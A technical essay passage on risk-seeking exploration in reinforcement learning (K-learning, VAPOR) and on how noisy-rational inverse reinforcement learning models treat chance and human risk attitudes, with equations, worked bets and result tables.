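- Independent uncertain amounts have certainty equivalents that add, so the mean reward separates from what comes later. It contributes at most its expected value plus a bonus of about σ²/(2αn), where n is the number of times the agent has tried the action.
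- By Hölder's inequality, the certainty equivalent of a weighted average is at most the weighted average of the certainty equivalents. The transition probabilities therefore stay outside the logarithm.
- The exponential of a maximum is at most the sum of the exponentials, which replaces the maximum over actions with a log-sum-exp.

If the agent doesn't know the transition probabilities either, it uses their average p̄ under its beliefs and pays itself a second bonus. With mean rewards between 0 and 1 in an episode of L steps, a mistake about the next state at step l can change the later return by at most L − l. The 2021 version of O'Donoghue's *Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds* arrives at

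K(s,a) = E[μ(s,a)] + (σ² + (L − l)²)/(2αn) + Σ p̄(s'|s,a) α log Σ exp(K(s',a')/α),

with n counted as 1 for untried actions. The agent chooses actions with probability proportional to exp(K/α). Apart from the bonus, this is the fixed-dynamics backup applied to the agent's average model. K-learning is thus risk-seeking about its ignorance and risk-neutral about chance, and without the bonus it reduces to soft Q-learning.

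The temperature falls with the number of episodes t, roughly as √(log t/t). Under plain inference, a falling temperature made the optimism worse. Here the bonus scales roughly as √t/n for an action taken n times, so it shrinks for actions the agent takes often and grows for those it rarely takes.

For S states, A actions and T steps in total, O'Donoghue proves that the regret, averaged over the prior, is at most

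2√((σ² + L²) L S A T log A (1 + log(T/L))).

Total regret therefore grows only slightly faster than √T, so the average loss per step shrinks towards zero. Up to logarithmic factors, the bound matches the best known one for Thompson sampling and is within a factor of √L of the theoretical minimum. The bound assumes a correct prior. A wrong prior that doesn't rule out the truth multiplies the regret by a constant factor.

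O'Donoghue tested the method on DeepSea, an L-by-L grid where the only valuable reward is in the far corner and the agent must move right at every step to reach it. Each move right carries a small penalty, so no reward along the way encourages the agent to continue. Soft Q-learning failed to solve grids larger than 14-by-14 within 100,000 episodes, while K-learning and Thompson sampling scaled best of the methods tested. In one run on a 50-by-50 grid, K-learning was collecting the reward consistently by episode 1,000, when soft Q-learning had not yet crossed half the grid.

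### Exploration that follows through

A long plan adds a difficulty that Problem 1 lacks. *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (Tarbouriech, Lattimore and O'Donoghue, 2023) uses a chain of L states whose end gives a reward of 1 or −1 with equal probability. Each step towards the end gives a tiny negative reward, and leaving the chain early gives a reward of zero. The optimal plan is either to leave at once or to go all the way to the end.

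Suppose the agent picks each action with the probability that the action is optimal in that state. It then leaves with probability one half at every state, so it needs on the order of 2^L episodes to reach the end, as soft Q-learning does. But once it has taken the first step it should continue, because that step was only justified if the end is worth 1. Tarbouriech and colleagues therefore compute the probability that the optimal policy visits each state and takes each action there. A policy based on this probability reaches the end in two episodes on average, as does Thompson sampling, which keeps one sampled environment for a whole episode.

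Computing these probabilities exactly is intractable for most problems, so they approximate them with a method called VAPOR. Let λ(s,a) be the probability that a policy visits s and takes a, and let σ(s,a) measure the agent's uncertainty about the reward there. VAPOR maximises

Σ λ(s,a) (E[r(s,a)] + σ(s,a) √(−2 log λ(s,a))).

The square root comes from giving every state and action its own temperature and choosing each temperature to make the bound as tight as possible. Where the agent knows the reward, σ is zero and the agent has no incentive to vary its behaviour. K-learning is nearly the special case of VAPOR in which all the temperatures are equal. The two have the same regret bound, but VAPOR learned faster on DeepSea. On 57 Atari video games, a simplified version of VAPOR for neural networks reached a standard agent's best performance in about half as many frames as that agent needed,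 and two-thirds as many as an agent with a fixed entropy bonus needed.

*Efficient Exploration via Epistemic-Risk-Seeking Policy Optimization* (O'Donoghue, 2023) adapts K-learning to policy-gradient training. The algorithm adjusts the policy to raise a risk-seeking value while adjusting the temperature α to lower that value. The temperature settles where the policy's average entropy equals the average of σ²/(2α²), where σ is the agent's uncertainty about rewards, so it falls as the agent becomes more certain. The algorithm estimates σ from the disagreement among an ensemble of reward predictors. Training repeatedly on old data could make the predictors agree too soon, so the algorithm stores random noise with each reward to keep σ tied to the number of real observations.

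This method solved DeepSea grids up to size 100, while Bootstrapped DQN, a neural-network approximation to Thompson sampling, failed on grids larger than about 50. The regret guarantee covers exact solutions of the underlying problem. O'Donoghue knows of no such guarantee for the practical algorithm, which takes approximate gradient steps.

### Noise that teaches little

Giving a larger bonus to actions with more uncertain values is a rough rule, because trials differ in how much they reduce uncertainty. Suppose the beliefs about two actions' values both have variance 1. An observation with noise variance 1 halves the first variance, while an observation with noise variance 9 lowers the second only to 0.9. Exponential utility over the belief gives both actions the same bonus.

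*Not all uncertainty is alike* (Piray, 2026) studies actions whose true values drift over time and whose rewards are noisy. Drift and noise both make the agent less certain, but Piray proves that the optimal exploration bonus never falls as drift increases and never rises as noise increases. This is because drift gives the agent something new to learn, while noise makes each observation less informative.

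Piray then uses planning by inference to derive a practical rule with the same properties, conditioning on success at every future step. The optimality variables follow an S-shaped curve, so noise in the rewards weakens the link between true value and success, which shrinks the bonus. If they followed an exponential instead, normally distributed noise would multiply the probability of success by the same factor for every possible true value, leaving the inferred value unchanged.

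Some exploration methods still don't separate randomness in the environment from uncertainty about the model. A well-known strategy plans for the most favourable model that fits the data, but finding that model and the best policy together is usually intractable. *Tractable Optimism* (Bhole, Mahmoudi Filabadi and colleagues) replaces the hard limit on plausible models with a KL penalty for departing from the current estimate. When the policy and transition penalties have equal weight, this is plain inference applied to the estimated dynamics. The method can then use the linear equation and the path-integral solution, which averages exp(return/α) over simulated runs.

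Bhole and colleagues justify the exploration bonus with a different calculation, which applies the exponential only to uncertainty about the model's parameters. To second order, this adds Var[J]/(2α), where J is the policy's expected return for given parameters and the variance is over the agent's beliefs. This bonus disappears once the agent knows the parameters. The path-integral version also applies the exponential to the randomness the model predicts, so at α = 1 an agent that knows the bet's odds perfectly would still value it at 1.85. Raising the temperature α as data accumulate would reduce this error. Bhole and colleagues leave the schedule and a regret guarantee as open questions and report no experiments.

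### When the randomness is another learner

In a team, outcomes that look random to one agent may come from a partner that is still learning. Suppose two agents share a reward of 4 if both choose a joint action, 1 if both play safe, and 0 if they choose differently. If the partner currently chooses the joint action 10% of the time, the expected reward is 0.4 for the joint action and 0.9 for playing safe. Two risk-neutral learners therefore reinforce each other's choice to play safe. At α = 1, the certainty equivalents are 1.85 for the joint action and 0.93 for playing safe, so optimistic learners move towards the joint action, and it becomes more likely to succeed as both do so.

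*Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) builds optimism into a value function that takes the certainty equivalent over the agents' joint actions and an ordinary average over next states. For deterministic policies, the optimism disappears and the value equals the true return. In a small grid game that penalizes agents for narrowly missing the best meeting point, risk-neutral learning settled on a safer but worse point, while the optimistic version found the best one.

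The evidence from a harder task is weaker. When two agents had to balance a ball on a table, the best optimistic setting scored 169.2 on average over ten runs, compared with 167.1 for independent Q-learning, whose standard deviation was 4.1. The algorithm for this task also assumes deterministic transitions. It averages exponentials of sampled outcomes, so in a random environment its estimates would be optimistic about the random transitions as well as the partner's behavior.

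### Searches that keep only the best result

Risk-seeking can also be right when the odds never change. A program searching for a faster algorithm or a new material may need only one excellent result, and it can discard its failures. In the bet, the best of n gambles is worth 4 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) on average, which is 0.76 for two attempts, 1.08 for three and 2.61 for ten. The best of any number of safe actions is worth 1, so gambling is better with three or more attempts.

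Two objectives express this aim when a language model generates the attempts. A best-of-many objective maximises the expected highest score among n attempts, while an entropic objective maximises the certainty equivalent of a single attempt's score. Keeping the best of n attempts shifts the distribution of results by a KL divergence of at most log n − 1 + 1/n. By the KL identity, the expected best score can therefore exceed the certainty equivalent by at most α times that amount. For ten gambles at α = 1, the expected best score is at most 3.25.

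The two objectives can still give very different values. A one-in-a-million chance of scoring 20 has a certainty equivalent of 6.19 at α = 1, but is worth only 0.0002 to a search with ten attempts. A developer who knows how many attempts the search will make can set n directly, whereas the right temperature depends on the scale and distribution of the scores.

If the grader is deterministic and the model can learn any distribution of answers to a problem, giving the best answer every time maximizes both objectives and the average score. The entropic objective mainly changes how training reaches that optimum. Suppose 99% of attempts score 0.6 and 1% find an improvement that scores 0.7. At α = 0.02 and the same learning rate, the entropic gradient pushes the model towards the improvement about 12 times as strongly as the gradient of the average score.

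This extra push has drawbacks. Noisy scores, such as measured running times, bias training towards erratic answers, just as a random grader does. A model trained for the best of many attempts may also do badly for a user who makes only one. And a batch of 64 attempts has a 53% chance of not containing the rare improvement, in which case even a strong preference for it has no effect.

### Why exponential values are hard to learn

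The certainty equivalent is awkward to estimate because the log of a sample average is biased. Many algorithms therefore learn Z = exp(Q/α), which is an ordinary average of exponentials. But at α = 1, a return of 100 gives a Z of about 10⁴³, which is too large for the standard 32-bit floating-point format, and a return of −100 gives a Z so close to zero that training can hardly use it.

In *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic*, Granados and Pacheco (2026) examined this failure on CartPole, a simple balancing task. They trained a network to predict Z with 1/α set to −1, −0.1, 0.1 and 1. Estimates and gradients nearly vanished for the negative values and grew by orders of magnitude for the positive ones. Only one of the four runs learned an optimal policy.

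Their remedy keeps the exponential out of the network. The network outputs x, an estimate of log Z, and training compares it with a target y on the same scale. The gradient of the squared error between exp(x) and exp(y) contains the factor

exp(x) (exp(x) − exp(y)) = exp(x + max(x,y)) f(x,y),

where f always lies between −1 and 1. Only the first exponential can become extreme, so the program subtracts a constant from its exponent and clips what remains. With this change, all four settings learned optimal policies on CartPole.

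In a pendulum task with zero-mean noise added to the reward in one region, the risk-seeking agent sought out the noisy region and the risk-averse agent avoided it. The risk-seeking agent preferred the randomness itself, since the noise did not change the average reward and visiting the region gave the agent no useful information. Both agents balanced the pendulum well, while an earlier exponential method learned poor policies in both the risk-seeking and risk-averse cases. On three simulated robots, risk-averse versions of the new method avoided the noisy regions and earned returns comparable to the strongest competing method's.

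Granados and Pacheco acknowledge that these measures may not stabilise training in every setting, and that the risk parameter still needs tuning for each task. Clipping is also a compromise, because it limits the influence of the extreme samples that an exponential criterion weights most heavily. Granados and Pacheco classify their 2025 model-based actor-critic method with Ebrahimi as an expectation-maximisation-style approach.

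K-learning largely avoids the problem. Its assumptions about the agent's beliefs turn the exponential average over environments into the additive bonus (σ² + (L − l)²)/(2αn), so a program doesn't have to estimate that average from samples. The remaining exponentials are in the log-sum-exp over actions, which a program can compute without overflow by subtracting the largest value first.

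## Noisy-rational models of human demonstrators

Inverse reinforcement learning finds the rewards that best explain a person's recorded behaviour, such as driving, handling a load or choosing between bets. People are inconsistent, so the method also needs a model of their errors. Most researchers use a noisy-rational (or Boltzmann-rational) model, in which a person chooses each option with probability proportional to the exponential of its value.

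When outcomes depend on chance, this description is incomplete. An option could be an action or a whole trajectory, and the person could average over chance before or after the exponential. Four versions matter here:

- The trajectory model gives each trajectory a probability proportional to exp(return/α) times the probabilities of its transitions.
- The foresight model supposes that the person knows in advance how every action would turn out, and averages the resulting choices over the possible outcomes.
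- The action-value model gives each action a probability proportional to exp(Q*/α), where Q* is the mean return from taking the action and behaving optimally afterwards.
- The causal model is the maximum-causal-entropy policy, which uses the fixed-dynamics backup.

The first two come from *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008). For the choice between a sure 1 and a one-in-ten chance of 4, the models make these predictions.

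| Model | Probability of gambling, α = 1 | Probability of gambling, α = 0.1 | Share of gambles that win, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory | 0.70 | almost 1 | 0.86 |
| Foresight | 0.34 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| Action-value | 0.35 | 0.002 | 0.10 |
| Causal | 0.35 | 0.002 | 0.10 |

The last two agree because the bet involves only one choice. Treating chance incorrectly leads to bad actions in a planner, and to wrong conclusions about what a person wants in a model of that person.

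### A person who sees the dice first

Ziebart and colleagues began with deterministic environments, where their model gives each plan a probability proportional to the exponential of its reward. To extend the model to random environments, they imagined that all random outcomes are drawn beforehand. Each draw fixes the next state for every action in every state. The environment is deterministic given a draw, so the original formula applies, and the model averages the result over all possible draws.

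The gamble would win with probability 0.1, and in that case the person takes it with probability e⁴/(e⁴ + e) = 0.95. It would lose with probability 0.9, and then the person takes it with probability 1/(1 + e) = 0.27. The average is 0.34, close to the risk-neutral 0.35. But the person in this model is much more likely to gamble when the gamble would win, and so wins 28% of the gambles they take, instead of 10%. At a temperature of 0.1, the person acts almost as if they knew the outcome in advance, gambling in the one case out of ten that wins and almost never otherwise.

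The number of lists grows exponentially with the number of state-action pairs, so twenty pairs with two outcomes each give more than a million lists. Ziebart and colleagues describe the exact calculation as generally intractable. They approximate it by assuming that randomness has little effect on behaviour and that the normalising constant is the same for every list, which gives the trajectory model.

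The second assumption fails badly in the bet. The normalising constant is e⁴ + e, or 57.3, when the gamble would win, and 1 + e, or 3.7, when it would lose. Treating the two as equal raises the weight of the winning list from 0.10 to 0.63 and the predicted rate of gambling from 0.34 to 0.70. The trajectory model's risk-seeking therefore began as a side effect of an approximation made to keep a sum tractable.

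### The 2008 algorithm and the taxi drivers

To compute the policy, the 2008 algorithm sets Z to 1 at the end of the task and works backwards with

Z(s,a) = exp(r(s)) Σ p(s'|s,a) Z(s'), summed over next states,

Z(s) = Σ Z(s,a), summed over actions.

The probability of an action is Z(s,a)/Z(s). Taking the logarithm of the first line gives log Z(s,a) = r(s) + log E[Z(s')], which is the optimistic backup at α = 1. The second line sums over actions, whereas plain inference averages over them, but this makes no difference if every state has the same number of actions.

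A forward pass then estimates how often the policy would visit each state, which gives the expected total for each feature, such as miles of motorway. The program adjusts the reward weights until these totals match those in the recorded behaviour.

Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers. The road network had over 300,000 segments and 900,000 possible transitions. They trained each model on a fifth of the usable trips, then used it to predict the routes of another 7,403 trips from their start and end points.

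| Model | Average share of route distance predicted | Trips at least 90% predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum-margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Action-value | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Trajectory | 78.8% | 53.0% |

This success is not evidence of how drivers treat chance. In the road network model, every turn leads to one road segment with certainty, so the trajectory and causal models make identical predictions.

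Travel times on real journeys vary randomly. In *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*, a follow-up paper, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues explain that they left random delays out of the state and put the expected duration of each segment into its cost. The model therefore averages delays before it takes the exponential. A road that always takes ten minutes has the same duration cost as one that takes five or fifteen minutes with equal probability, so we cannot tell from the fitted weights whether a driver prefers the first.

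The follow-up also calls the earlier treatment of random dynamics approximate, and proposes choosing the trajectory distribution with the highest entropy relative to the one that the transitions alone would produce. However, Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2020), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that minimising the KL divergence from that distribution, subject only to matching the features, gives the trajectory model again. To get the causal model, the optimisation must also exclude trajectory distributions that no policy can produce.

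### The objection to action values

Two inverse reinforcement learning methods published in 2007 used the action-value model. Ziebart and colleagues objected to the model in 2008, but their objection did not concern randomness in the environment.

Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B. At A, the driver can take route 3 or a road that later forks into routes 1 and 2. These two first moves have the same value, so the action-value model gives route 3 a probability of one half and routes 1 and 2 one quarter each. The trajectory model gives each route one third. On the way back from B, the forks come in a different order, so the action-value model's probabilities change even though the routes are the same.

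Researchers in language processing call this label bias. A route competes only with the alternatives at each fork, so routes with many forks lose probability, and the best route may not be the most likely. For example, if route 1 is worth 0.4 more than the others, the action-value model at α = 1 gives it a probability of 36% and route 3 a probability of 40%, whereas the trajectory model gives route 1 43% and each of the others 29%.

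In the taxi data, the average log-probability of a recorded trip was −6.85 under the trajectory model and −7.91 under the action-value model, so a typical trip was about 2.9 times as probable under the trajectory model. According to the follow-up paper, fitting rewards to action values is not a convex problem and can get stuck at a local optimum.

Counting whole routes also has a weakness. If a map lists two lanes of route 3 as separate routes, the trajectory model raises their combined share from one third to one half, although the driver has gained no real alternative. Economists illustrate the same flaw with identical buses painted in different colours.

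The causal model matches the trajectory model wherever the dynamics are deterministic, so it also avoids label bias and has the same problem with duplicates. Label bias concerns how noise adds up over successive choices, so avoiding it is no reason to take the exponential before averaging over chance. The action-value model was already risk-neutral in that respect.

### Expected reward inside the exponent

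In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020), Jeon, Milli and Dragan model many kinds of human feedback, including demonstrations, comparisons and corrections, as noisy choices from a set of options. Each option corresponds to a distribution over trajectories, and the human chooses it with probability proportional to the exponential of its expected reward. If the options are the two actions of the bet, the model gives a probability of 0.35 for gambling.

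The analyst still has to choose the right options. Listing the bet's three complete trajectories (safe, win and lose) as options would treat the person as choosing the outcome as well as the action. The predicted rate of gambling would then be 0.95, even higher than under the trajectory model, because the formula would no longer include the odds.

Economists derive the causal model from different assumptions. Osa and colleagues list "structural estimation of MDPs" as another name for inverse reinforcement learning. In the standard economic version, the person makes no errors, but each action carries a private random bonus that the analyst cannot see. If these bonuses are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution with mean zero, a person who maximises expected reward plus bonuses chooses each action with exactly the probability that the causal model assigns to it.

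This person sees the bonuses before acting and the random outcomes afterwards, as a real person might. The trajectory model can't be interpreted this way in a random environment, because the person would have to be able to influence the random outcomes.

### Inferring the value of a prize

The models differ more sharply when a program uses them to infer rewards from choices. Suppose someone chooses between a certain reward of 1 and a one-in-ten chance of a prize, with nothing for losing, and gambles half the time. Setting α = 1 fixes the reward scale. Under each model, the person's value for the prize, W, is then the one that makes the two actions equally attractive.

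Under the causal model, 0.1 W = 1, so W = 10. Under the trajectory model, log(0.9 + 0.1 exp(W)) = 1, so W = 2.9. This model assumes that people overrate long shots, so a small prize is enough to explain the gambling. The foresight model has no solution. In nine cases out of ten the person would see that the gamble was about to lose, so the model predicts at most 34% gambling for any prize.

Both fitted models reproduce the observed choices, so data from this one bet cannot tell them apart. They separate when the odds change.

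| Chance of winning | Gambling, causal model with W = 10 | Gambling, trajectory model with W = 2.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 0.9999 | 0.87 |

An assistant that acts on the inferred reward can cause serious harm in a new situation. If the person is risk-neutral and values the prize at 10, an assistant that infers a value of 2.9 would give up a guaranteed prize for a guaranteed reward of 3.

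### Treating bad luck as a preference

The figure of 2.9 comes from fitting only the person's actions. An exact fit of the trajectory model also uses the outcomes as evidence about rewards, which gives stranger results.

Gleave and Toyer write out the log-likelihood of a demonstration under the causal model. The transition probabilities only add a constant that does not depend on the rewards, so chance outcomes affect the program's inference only through the actions that follow them. Under the trajectory model, the log-likelihood is the return of the whole run, plus the same kind of constant, minus log Z. A run that ended well by chance therefore counts as evidence that the person values such endings.

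In the example, the person gambles in 50% of runs and wins in 5% of all runs. The trajectory model fits these data best when it also gives winning runs a probability of 5%, which requires W = 0.64. According to the model, someone who cared about the prize would have won more often. The policy for W = 0.64 gambles only 29% of the time, so the fit does not reproduce the person's actions.

The 2008 algorithm avoids this because its forward pass uses the true transition probabilities, and it would infer 2.9. Snoswell and colleagues point out that, as a result, the algorithm does not compute the trajectory model's exact probabilities. Their proof uses an environment in which every action leads to every state with equal probability. The 2008 algorithm then predicts the same visits whatever the rewards are, while the exact model predicts more visits to rewarding states. The criticism is mathematically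 correct, but a real person in that environment could not influence where they went, so an observer would see the visits that the 2008 algorithm predicts.

Snoswell and colleagues built an exact algorithm and compared it with two versions of an older algorithm on FrozenLake, a small grid game with slippery ice. Each algorithm learned from 50 games played by an optimal policy. The error was the value lost by following the learned rewards instead of the true ones, summed over all states. It averaged 55.2 for the exact algorithm, and 634.0 and 596.7 for the two older versions.

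More demonstrations did not reduce the exact algorithm's error to zero. Snoswell and colleagues attribute this to the optimal policy, which reaches the goal in only about 82% of games. After they removed the failed games from the data, the error fell to 0.0. One would expect this from a model that treats bad luck as evidence of preference, because a careful player who slips into a hole would then appear not to mind holes much.

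The comparison does not test the causal model, because both older algorithms belong to the trajectory model. The large gap between the old and new algorithms may also have a cause other than their treatment of chance. The older algorithms assume that all demonstrations have the same length, but in FrozenLake the lengths vary. The 2008 algorithm also did badly on taxi routes in Porto, where transitions were deterministic. It predicted a median of 31.4% of the distance, compared with 64.3% for the exact algorithm and 50.5% for a simple shortest-path rule.

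Neural-network methods raise the same issue. Guided cost learning estimates rewards by weighting sampled trajectories according to their exponentiated return. Gleave and Toyer explain that this method relies on the trajectory formula and is sound only when the dynamics are deterministic. They add that a later method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, can be derived from the causal model, but that many of its key results also hold only in deterministic environments.

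### Caution that the trajectory model cannot explain

Since plain inference caps the effect of a possible loss, the trajectory model has trouble with careful people. Suppose that a driver can overtake on a blind bend, with a 10% chance of a crash, or wait, which costs 1. At α = 1 the trajectory model gives overtaking a probability of at least

0.9 / (0.9 + exp(−1)) = 0.71,

however bad the crash.

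Now suppose the driver overtakes only one time in twenty. The causal model infers a crash cost of 39. No crash cost reproduces this behaviour under the trajectory model, because that model predicts overtaking at least 47% of the time for any positive temperature and any positive cost of waiting.

Fitting the model doesn't reveal this, because the fitting program adjusts whichever rewards are free to vary until the predictions match the driver's behaviour. If the reward for waiting is free, its fitted value is about +2.8, which implies that the driver enjoys waiting. This happens even if the reward for a crash is set to minus infinity. The fitted model then predicts that the same driver waits 94% of the time on a straight, empty road where overtaking is safe. If the true reward for waiting is −1, the driver overtakes there 73% of the time.

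An analyst can check for this fault without knowing the true rewards. Gleave and Toyer note that no policy can make a trajectory more likely than its least likely transition. If a fitted model gives gamblers an 86% chance of winning a game where the true chance is 10%, the analyst can spot the error before using the model to make decisions.

### Tests with simulated demonstrators

In the pursuit experiment in the 2010 paper by Ziebart and colleagues, the causal model predicted the behavior of simulated agents better than the optimistic backup did. The paper reports this comparison as a plot of perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns higher probability to the actions taken. The agents had simple goals. Each gained or lost between 0 and 1 by sharing a square with each of the others, and the game continued after one caught another. Some still behaved in surprisingly complex ways, such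 as an evader that would help its pursuer corner a more desirable target so that the pursuer would spare it.

The same paper applies the causal model to two other tasks. The first was hovering a simulated helicopter, with demonstrations from a controller that chose actions noisily. From five flights of 100 steps, the causal model inferred costs whose optimal controller did at least as well as the demonstrations. Maximum-margin planning did poorly because no cost function made the noisy flights optimal.

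In the second task, a simulated mechanic tested and replaced parts until a car started, weighing the owner's costs against profit and time. The causal model predicted the mechanic's actions better than a model based on past frequencies, even with a tenth of the training data. Neither task included the trajectory model, so the results support noisy-rational modelling in general more than they support the causal treatment of chance.

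Other researchers infer rules instead of rewards. *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia, 2020) applies the causal model to tasks that the agent either completes or fails, where success can depend on everything it has done so far. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (McPherson, Stocking and Sastry, 2021) uses the same model to infer which states and actions a demonstrator is avoiding.

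In a deterministic world, a single visit to a state proves that the demonstrator does not forbid it, but in a random world the visit may be an accident. McPherson and colleagues therefore let each constraint limit the probability of entering a state. Their program finds the riskiest action that the demonstrator took near that state and normally sets the limit just high enough to permit that action. It then adds constraints one at a time, each time choosing the one that makes the demonstrations most likely.

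They tested this on 100 simulated walks across a grid. A move went in the intended direction with probability 0.9 and otherwise in one of the seven other directions. By the fifth step the program had recovered the true constraints in the region the walks covered. The sixth constraint it added was wrong, because the remaining true ones lay outside that region.

The test provides little evidence about attitudes to risk. McPherson and colleagues fixed the limit at 0.25 for both the true and candidate constraints. An intended move enters a square with probability 0.9 and a slip enters a particular neighbouring square with probability 0.014, so the limit only separates deliberate moves from accidents. They also did not compare the causal model with the trajectory model.

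As in the pursuit experiment, the demonstrators in the other tests were programs that maximised expected reward, apart from noise, so a risk-neutral model should predict them well.

### How people treat risk

People are often not risk-neutral. In *Risk-Sensitive Optimal Feedback Control Accounts for Sensorimotor Behavior under Uncertainty* (2010), Nagengast, Braun and Wolpert asked people to steer a virtual ball towards a target while random disturbances pushed it. The players lost points for missing the target and for the effort of steering. The experimenters varied the strength of the disturbances. This is a clean test of risk-neutrality because a risk-neutral controller in a task of this kind steers equally hard at every noise level.

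A simplified version with one push shows what each model predicts. The ball starts one unit from the target. The player pushes it by u, and random noise then moves it again. The total penalty is u² plus the final squared error. The table gives the average push at α = 1. The risk-averse player also evaluates the noise using a certainty equivalent at temperature −10.

| Variance of the noise | Trajectory model | Causal model | Risk-averse model |
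|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.63 |

As the noise grows, the trajectory model predicts that people will count more on favorable noise to move the ball to its target. Nagengast and colleagues found that people's strategies became more pessimistic, as a risk-averse controller's would. The causal model does not predict this change, and the trajectory model predicts the opposite one.

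*When Humans Aren't Optimal* (Kwon et al., 2020) makes a similar point about robots that work with people. People tend to choose a sure $100 over an 80% chance of $130, although the gamble is worth $104 on average. A risk-neutral noisy-rational model gives the gamble a probability above one half at every temperature. So does the trajectory model, which values the gamble at $104 or more. In the paper's user studies, a model based on cumulative prospect theory predicted people's choices more accurately, and the robot collaborated more safely and efficiently as a result.

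Cumulative prospect theory, which Tversky and Kahneman published in 1992, replaces probabilities with decision weights that overstate small chances and understate large ones. It also gives losses more weight than gains. With the typical parameters they estimated, an 80% chance of $130 is worth a sure $74, below its mean of $104. The first section's bet, a 10% chance of 4, is worth a sure 0.59, above its mean of 0.40.

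The same person can therefore be risk-averse about a likely gain and risk-seeking about a long shot. No single temperature in an exponential utility reproduces this, because every gamble is valued above its mean if the temperature is positive and below it if the temperature is negative. The trajectory model could fit people fairly well on long shots alone. At a temperature of about 4.7, it gives the bet the same value, 0.59.

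It fails for rare losses, where people tend to be cautious. With the same estimates, a 10% chance of a loss gets a decision weight of 0.17. Someone with these preferences would accept a sure loss of 1 to avoid a 10% chance of losing 7.5, while a risk-neutral person would do so only if the possible loss exceeded 10. The trajectory model at α = 1 would never make the sure loss the more likely choice, however large the possible loss.

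### Separating rewards from attitudes to risk

The causal model assumes that the demonstrator is risk-neutral. If this is wrong, it can distort the inferred rewards, just as wrongly assuming optimism can. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) builds the assumption into its definition of inverse reinforcement learning, which is finding a reward function from demonstrations and then a policy that maximises the expected sum of rewards. This definition has no separate term for risk, so a program that follows it has to explain a demonstrator's caution through the rewards. McPherson and colleagues suggest that risk-sensitive models or prospect theory may describe human experts better, but leave this to future work.

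The prize example shows how large the error can be. The person again chooses a one-in-ten chance of the prize over a sure 1 half the time, with noise at α = 1. The inferred prize now depends on the transition price ω of the two-price formulation, which is the temperature at which the person is assumed to evaluate chance. The last column gives each fitted model's prediction for a second choice, between a sure 5 and a 50% chance of the same prize.

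| Assumed attitude to chance | Inferred prize | Predicted gambling in the second choice |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory model, ω = 1 | 2.9 | 0.06 |
| Mildly risk-seeking, ω = 10 | 7.2 | 0.32 |
| Risk-neutral (causal model) | 10 | 0.50 |
| Mildly risk-averse, ω = −10 | 30 | 0.81 |

If the person is mildly risk-averse, the causal model underestimates the prize by a factor of three. If the person is slightly more risk-averse, at ω = −9, no prize would be large enough to make them gamble half the time.

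All four rows fit the first choice equally well, so collecting more data on it would not help distinguish them. The second choice does distinguish them because it offers the same prize at different odds. To learn both what people want and how they feel about risk, a program needs demonstrations in which the odds vary and a model that estimates people's attitude to risk instead of fixing it in advance.
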